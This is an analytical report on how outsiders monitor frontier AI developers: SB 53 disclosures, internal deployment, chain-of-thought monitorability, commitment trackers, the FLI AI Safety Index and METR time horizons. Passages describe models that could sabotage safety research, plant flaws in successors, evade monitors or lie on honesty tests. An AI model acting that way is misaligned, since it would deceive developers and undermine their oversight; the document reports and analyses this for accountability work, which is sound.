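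| Subject | Public | Government only | Nobody outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | The framework, with reasons for material changes | Usually nothing more in California | Redacted passages, internal debate about where to set thresholds |
| A released model | System card or transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | The model report to the EU's AI Office | Complete test logs and most raw data |
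| A model in internal use | The framework's general approach, and whatever the company volunteers | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | The full assessments, detailed records of what the model did |
| Incidents | Anonymised annual information from 2027, and any account the company publishes | Individual incident reports | Near misses that fall outside the legal definitions |

### Models used inside the company

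The least visible part of AI development is what companies do internally with unreleased models. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Thousands of employees could therefore use a new model for months without triggering a public report.

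Outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, and they may not know that it exists. This is a serious gap for anyone tracking progress towards AGI, because developers increasingly use their models to do AI research. Charnock and colleagues point out that an internal model may have access to model weights and training systems that no customer can reach. A model with the wrong goals could manipulate safety research, or plant flaws in its successor's code or training data.

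The paper defines internal deployment as the use of a model for "privileged" work, such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This definition is better for monitoring than one that includes only unreleased models, which would exclude a model that writes most of a company's training code once it was released.

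Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models. They would give priority to four, which they think would be useful to outsiders at little cost to the companies:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
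- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The companies have reasons to withhold answers to some of the other questions. Disclosing the share of computing power that goes to internal models, for example, could reveal a company's research strategy or prompt its rivals to speed up. Details of a monitoring system could help people, and perhaps the model itself, evade it. The paper proposes that companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. It suggests a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly.

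Companies have already disclosed some facts about their internal use of models. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development, and that it set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before wide internal use. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself. But each company chose what to reveal, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

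Checking the answers would be harder than getting them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic, because a record deters lying only if someone has a fair chance of finding out the truth, which is difficult with internal models. The main exception so far is METR's risk report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

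### What companies reveal about how models reason

Developers use automated systems to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI has said that such a system would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, if it had been running. The method works only as long as the chain of thought remains a good guide to what the model is doing, so outsiders have an interest in knowing whether that is changing.

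*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares what the three leading developers had disclosed on this subject by mid-October. It uses five indicators, each tied to a condition for monitoring to work. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, people must be able to read the text, and the text must be faithful, meaning it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The monitoring system must also catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the text must help it do so.

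All three companies got the same grade on every indicator, but they had disclosed different things.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Grade for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the raw text and details of the model's architecture | Gave METR access to raw text in a pilot; would "generally seek" to share highly relevant architectural details with evaluators | Gave METR access in the same pilot; hasn't categorically confirmed press reports about GPT-6 Astra's design | Gave METR access in the same pilot; says it may share raw text when a specific check justifies it | Partial |
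| Readability | Evidence based on its own definition | Evidence based on its own definition | Scores of the kind that the report recommends | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Scores for unfaithful reasoning in its behavioural audits | Its own tests, in system cards | Separate research papers, but no systematic results in its safety reports | Partial |
| Detection of harmful behaviour | Results on deliberately difficult data and tests of covert sabotage | Combined results for ordinary conditions, separate ones for adversarial conditions | Results from sabotage tests, a version of an internal codebase and traps for the model | Partial |
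| Uplift, or how much the text helps a monitoring system | Comparison with and without the text on a sabotage test | Comparisons in system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first to include them | Comparison of actions alone, text alone and both | Full |

A "full" grade means only that a company reported the information, not that the result was good or that anyone outside the company had confirmed it. Even on uplift, the companies used different tasks and measures, so a reader can't rank them. Davies and Bearman conclude that disclosing all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each. But by their own grades, no company has gone beyond partial disclosure on four of the five, which weakens this argument. They worked from public documents and recommend that someone with deeper access repeat the exercise.

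The disclosures did include bad news. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" than that of earlier models, though it still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Outsiders would have struggled to establish any of this without the raw reasoning text. OpenAI still released Astra, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

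### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and named its RSP as an example. But on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the act took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from the RSP. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply.

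Anthropic said the new document would serve as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The RSP would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the legal requirements. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic lists them under one heading on a web page about its voluntary commitments. But SB 53 allows the state to seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its compliance framework, while breaking a purely voluntary promise does not in itself violate the act.

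The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects to this arrangement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which covers the group's findings, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On this account, the law can enforce only the vague framework, not the detailed promises in the RSP. Gallagher argues that independent audits wouldn't solve the problem, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a standard it had designed to be easy. The proposed remedy is for someone other than the companies to write the standards, as already happens in accounting.

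Anthropic's defenders have mostly argued for flexible policies in general. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the RSP rewrite he led, which dropped the company's promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. He argued that a rigid commitment can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and that staff who think a rule is unreasonable will satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opposing voice, thinks that prescribing so little is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. There is also a case for having two documents, because if every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would want the policy to be very short, and outsiders would learn less about the company's plans.

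Gallagher is right that the arrangement keeps the law from directly covering Anthropic's more ambitious promises. It probably made less difference to the pause promise, because even if the RSP had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove that promise, provided it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The company did publish its reasons.

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, but version 3.0 of the RSP dropped its references to all three, as Williams and Freund noted. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to compliance documents, so on a plain reading it also applies to what Anthropic writes in the RSP, even if the RSP is voluntary.

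### What disclosure and monitoring can each provide

Some facts can come only from inside a company. Testing a released product would not show what proportion of changes to a training pipeline a human expert reviews, or how many employees can use an unreleased model. Large developers are also liable under SB 53 for publishing a misleading account of catastrophic risk, whereas a forecaster who gets the same risk wrong loses only reputation. The act would not normally cover an executive's claim that AGI has arrived.

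Outside monitors can choose which questions to ask. Davies and Bearman started from 21 possible indicators and picked those that were most informative to outsiders and practical to report, whether or not the answers would suit the companies. They also compared three developers' reports and showed that each used words such as "faithfulness" differently, which a reader of a single system card could easily miss.

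Monitors also have less to lose than developers do from finding a dangerous ability in a model. Under Anthropic's old policy, such a finding could have forced the company to slow down. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. An outside evaluator would have no product launch to delay, but one who depends on the company for access has other reasons to be careful.

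## Checking companies against their promises, and grading them

To check a company against its published promises, a person needs the text of the promises, a record of what the company did, and the patience to compare them, but no access to the company's models. Small nonprofits and individuals do much of this work. Some look for particular promises a company has broken, while others grade each company's overall conduct.

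### How a commitment tracker works

Monitors first need to keep dated copies of every policy, because they have to judge a company by the version in force when it acted. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three versions of the company's safety framework, from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed on 17 April 2026. Anyone judging a model that Google released in February 2026 therefore has to use the September 2025 version, which is no longer current.

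The tracker then compares each version with the last, line by line. A company's list of changes is a good place to start, but it may leave something out, and the tracker may also miss something. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a journalist reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest safety promises. He later added that a marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version history page did discuss the change, although the page itself didn't highlight it.

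The hard part is matching a clause to an event, because the clause has to be specific enough that an event could show the company broke it. A promise not to release a model that scores above a given number on a named test is specific enough, but a promise to "take security seriously" is not.

A careful tracker asks the company for comment before publishing, and the answer often narrows the charge. A year after the White House commitments of 2023, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta confirmed that it didn't test for that specifically, but it made the gap look smaller by adding that it did assess whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own.

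The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in early 2024, runs two of the best-known trackers. It is funded by donations, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. Its Seoul Tracker assesses the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments on five components of their promises. The group's first findings were mostly critical, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. Journal of Cyber Policy carried these findings as a press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies have joined the commitments since the summit.

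The group's other tracker, Watchtower, records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The Midas Project also campaigns on what it finds. It tries to mobilise employees and customers against companies that backtrack, and more than 10,000 people signed an open letter to OpenAI that it helped organise. Its evidence may well be good, but it acts more as an advocate than a neutral judge, so someone else should also consider the companies' side.

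One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, ran both AI Lab Watch, which rated companies on their safety practices, and AI Safety Claims, which reviewed what companies said about their own safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, lists their last updates as 15 September and 1 September 2025. The ratings are therefore too old to be much of a guide to companies today, though some of Stein-Perlman's analysis is still useful, as the first of four Watchtower cases shows.

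### OpenAI and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model that the company classed as "High" for cybersecurity.

The relevant clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the ability, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards for each danger level. At the High level for cybersecurity, the table requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) "for large-scale internal deployment". Readers of news reports about a product launch could easily miss that this clause is about use by OpenAI's own staff. The Midas Project said that OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place.

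OpenAI more or less conceded this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal risks. But it disputed what the rule meant, calling its own wording "ambiguous" and saying it had intended to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long, harmful operation without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it was "confident in our compliance".

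OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but in the column about harms. The safeguards column has no such condition, although it contains others, such as "for external deployment", so whoever drafted it knew how to limit a requirement. Under a second table, a model with long-range autonomy and any High ability needs a safeguards report on misalignment. That rule would not be redundant even if a High rating for cybersecurity were already enough, because it would also cover a model that was High only for biology.

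AI Lab Watch had read the framework the same way as the Midas Project before the dispute began. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in passing that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment. Nobody had a stake in the answer then, so the post is better evidence than the opinions people offered in February. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that month, for example, that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

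Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that, and it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI, a US government testing centre, saw it still finding new things after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of a set of challenges from the security company Irregular that required planning and executing attacks in several stages.

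The case that OpenAI didn't follow its framework as written is strong. A court would have to decide whether the company broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The state attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. After publishing Nolan's story, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher up.

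### Google and the missing evaluation

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, compared this with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% and cited a clause in Google's framework that promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The group found no new risk evaluation for the update.

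Comparing a slow reasoning mode with the ordinary model exaggerates the jump, since extra reasoning time alone raises scores. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think, and the rise from there to 84.6% is still a material increase in the ordinary sense. It also wasn't limited to puzzles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) claims gold-medal performance on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad.

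Google changed its answer when the Midas Project pressed it. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The company then added that it had done further safety evaluations, and said these confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing the updated Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher inferred that the update had been running on this new model all along.

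That inference is plausible but unproven. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so the spokesperson's first answer might have been narrowly true. The card also weakens the original charge, because it reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. Google found the model below its warning thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for manipulation, for AI research and for misalignment. The model reached the warning threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the more serious level above it.

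So Google did evaluate the system, or a close relative of it, but published the results a week late. It could even have finished the evaluation before 12 February, in which case it broke no promise to test. The remaining charge concerns publication, because for seven days people could use a much stronger system while Google referred them to the tests of a weaker one. That is a moderate charge, less alarming than the claim that Google skipped its safety tests.

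### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI's framework contained a rule with a number in it, which is rare. The company was slow to publish it. According to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, the Midas Project noticed in May 2025 that xAI had missed a deadline it had set itself, 10 May, for the final version. That version came out in August, six months after the date that companies had agreed in Seoul.

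The rule used MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when a prompt gives it a reason to. According to Gallagher, the rule barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the test. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for writing code.

On these facts, the charge is the strongest of the four, because the only question of interpretation is whether the rule covers coding models. Gallagher also has a good reply to xAI's defence. A coding model often acts on a computer with little supervision, so a dishonest one may be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot. But the account comes from the accuser, so anyone repeating it should first check whether xAI's framework contains an exemption and confirm the score in its model card.

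Gallagher also says that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. Gallagher must have meant the dishonesty rate, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time could have been over the limit. The rule is also lenient, since a model that lies in nearly half the tests can pass. The one-point margin means little, because on a test with a thousand questions, chance alone could move the result by about three points in either direction.

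### Anthropic and the dropped pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute describe its replacement as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic was open about the change. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes the new policy's argument that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME much the same thing.

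Engadget also noted that the announcement came in the same week as an ultimatum from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. The timing is only weak evidence that the two were connected. Rewriting a long policy usually takes more than a week, and the Pentagon dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, on which Anthropic was still refusing to give way.

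This case is a weak accusation of rule-breaking, because Anthropic had always been free to amend its policy and did so openly. But it is the most important of the four as evidence of how far voluntary promises can be relied on. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made this one in 2023. Gallagher cites two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

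The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since also weakened or voided their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news in the index, ahead of the grades. A tracker that recorded only violations would have missed these changes, because a company that drops a promise before acting against it hasn't violated it.

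Counting violations also favors companies that promise nothing. The institute reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework, so Watchtower can't find them in violation of one. They would all rank ahead of Anthropic on number of broken promises, and a company that cared only about its record would write vaguer policies. One way to avoid this problem is to grade every company against the same standard, whatever it has promised.

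### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since 2024. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators are test results, such as scores on Stanford's safety benchmarks. Most concern what a company has written or done, such as whether it pays people who find flaws in its models or how it treats whistleblowers.

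The institute's staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the other four didn't. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades to score each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

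The letters correspond to numbers on the scale that American universities use, where B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3 and so on down to 0 for F. Anyone can therefore try to reproduce the overall scores. Anthropic got C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for its safety framework, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

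The published score is 2.66. The same calculation gives too low a result for every other company as well.

| Company | Overall grade | Published score | Average of the six letters | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 | Yes |
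| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 | No |

All nine recalculated averages are too low, which suggests that the institute rounds down. If it rounded to the nearest letter, some should have come out too high. The overall grades fit this too. Anthropic received a C+, although its 2.66 is much closer to a B-.

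Rounding down makes small differences look large, though it isn't wrong. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one because its score was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI got an F because its score was 0.05 short of a D-. If five reviewers graded a domain and two of them had each graded OpenAI one step higher, such as a B- instead of a C+, its overall score would have risen by about 0.03, probably enough to keep the C+. The institute itself seems to have had trouble with OpenAI's grade, because the text of its report gives a C+ in one place and the table gives a C.

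Letter grades can also hide differences between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute says OpenAI leads the domain. That ranking is presumably based on unrounded scores, which the report doesn't give for individual domains.

The reviewers' freedom to choose their own weights matters more than the rounding. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so in current harms, one reviewer could have treated military work as decisive while another relied mostly on the benchmark scores. They might agree on every fact about a company and still grade it very differently, and readers couldn't tell from the average. The domains all count equally, so the ten indicators for information sharing together count as much as the four for existential safety, although a reader worried about losing control of AI might care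 far more about existential safety.

### Testing the index

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with in their academic work, but it means nobody outside can see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. An average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that one gave an A and several gave Ds. Publishing the range of grades for each domain, without names, would solve most of this problem.

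Confidentiality also makes it impossible to check for bias, and there are reasons to check. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Most are academics. But one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly sided with the Midas Project against OpenAI four months before the grading began. Another, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. On the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, he calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

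On the same page, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is much stronger than the report's own finding that several companies have weakened their promises to pause, some by making a pause depend on competitors.

People with firm views can grade fairly, and it would be hard to find seven experts on AI risk without such views. The institute acknowledges in its report's limitations section that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", and that letting experts set their own weights is in tension with keeping grades consistent. Neither statement helps readers work out how much the grades are affected.

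Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the Future of Life Institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A careful developer might reasonably refuse to sign, so this indicator measures agreement with the statement more than safety.

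The effect on the rankings is probably small. Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, and if its ten indicators counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. Leaving out the whole domain and averaging the other five letter grades lowers every company's result but keeps Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order.

The survey matters more for the evidence it supplies to other domains. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, used it to share details of their whistleblowing arrangements. The five companies that answered hold the top five places, though Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by just 0.01. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and dropped from fourth place to seventh. Its failure to answer may not have caused the drop, because companies that take safety seriously are probably more willing to answer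 questions about it, and the reviewers had other complaints about xAI, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors. But some of the gap between the top five and the rest must come from the extra information that the top five gave the reviewers.

### Two academic scorecards

Academic researchers used a stricter method to score 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. They broke the eight commitments down into 30 indicators, with criteria concrete enough for a scorer to decide whether a company had met each one. Two people applying these criteria to the same documents should get nearly the same result, which nobody could expect of the institute's reviewers. But a rubric like this can give a thin measure the same score as a thorough one, as long as both meet the criterion.

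OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The researchers scored what companies disclosed, so a zero means that outsiders had no evidence that the company was keeping its promise. A company may guard its weights and still score zero, because it has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

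Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to score what developers disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. It doesn't claim to measure safety. The average score rose to 58 in the 2024 edition and fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect a harder test, since the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

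The three rankings agree only in part. xAI does badly in both the Future of Life Institute's index and Stanford's transparency index. But Anthropic leads the institute's index, OpenAI leads on the White House commitments, and IBM, which has the best transparency score, isn't among the nine companies the institute grades. Most of these differences arise because the rankings measure different things. IBM doesn't train frontier models, so it can disclose almost everything about its systems without helping rivals much or revealing a serious danger. And a company could have kept all its 2023 White House commitments and still have no plan for superintelligence.

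Scorecards that agree may be relying on the same evidence. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the research behind them, from SaferAI, though the seven reviewers did their own scoring. For technical safety research, it built on AI Lab Watch's records. If SaferAI and the institute both rate a company's framework highly, that is stronger evidence than one high rating but weaker than two independent ones.

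### Whether a grade measures safety or publishing

These scorecards mostly measure what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety practice, and can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. On current harms, where reviewers can use measurements of the models themselves, the institute thinks benchmarks and known incidents probably understate the damage.

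A company could therefore improve its grade without making any model safer, by publishing a framework it already follows. The institute's web page lists ways to score higher "with relatively modest effort", and the first for DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai is to publish a full safety framework. Conversely, a company with excellent internal security but nothing about it on its website would get a poor grade, because the institute's reviewers would have no way of knowing about it.

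The reviewers sometimes considered companies' conduct as well as their documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Google DeepMind lost credit because of complaints of retaliation. Such judgements depend on journalists and former employees exposing the conduct, so they most disadvantage companies that reporters cover closely. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers counted the absence of reported whistleblower cases in the company's favour, while others thought there was little to evaluate.

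Publishing still deserves some credit in a safety grade. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published both its framework and a system card that described its monitoring as inadequate. A company that publishes neither is harder to catch, and a low grade for secrecy gives it some reason to publish. But the grade doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. Mistral got an F because reviewers found little evidence of precautions, though its models are weaker than Anthropic's and may not need as many. Anthropic got the best grade in the index, a C+, and its models are among those that could do the most harm if precautions failed.

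## Measuring what models can do from outside

None of these grades measures what a company's models can do. Outsiders can measure that themselves once they can use a model, but every figure they publish depends on which tasks they set, which people they compare the model with, what harness they run it in, what they count as success and how they combine the results into one number. METR explains most of these choices for its time horizons, which are probably the most widely quoted figures in the field.

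### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is a task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

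In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.

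The model then attempts the same tasks in a harness that lets it run commands and read the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, each with a limit on time and text, followed by checks for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results. It gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

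METR chooses h and β separately for each model so that the curve best fits that model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. A reader who sees only the 12-hour figure could easily think the model can be trusted with a day's work.

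To get error bars, METR repeats the calculation on many random resamples of its tasks and attempts, and the resulting ranges are wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours but a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval was too wide to show whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

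A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people also misread it as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced member of the team might finish a two-hour task sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

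In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time horizon measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. One of his objections is that the tasks are unrealistic, since a program scores them, no other people or AI agents are involved, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. METR listed these differences itself, and they are good reasons not to read a time horizon as a forecast about jobs.

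Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. This matters more for the horizons than for the trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if that ratio changed with task length, which is a real possibility because METR has measured so few of the longest tasks.

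### Combining many tests

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because weak models all score close to zero on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses a curve similar to METR's, with benchmark difficulty in place of human working time. Epoch estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. The index can therefore compare models that took mostly different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

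A point on this index has no meaning outside it, so a ten-point gain doesn't mean 10% progress toward any goal. The Indian Express reported that METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic came from the company's own version of the index. The ratio assumes that a point represents as much progress near the top of the scale as it does lower down. That assumption is a convention of the index, and a different scale could give a different ratio from the same test results.

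Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial AI models, runs a selection of tests and calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of the results. This index is easier to understand than Epoch's, but its scores depend heavily on which tests the company selects. A model's score can change when the company replaces a test, even if the model stays the same, so comparisons are fair only within one version of the index.

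### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how much of each game a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

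In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

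OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the effect was real. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on non-public games with both its own Standard harness and a Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's features for managing a model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others, for different amounts of reasoning:

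| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

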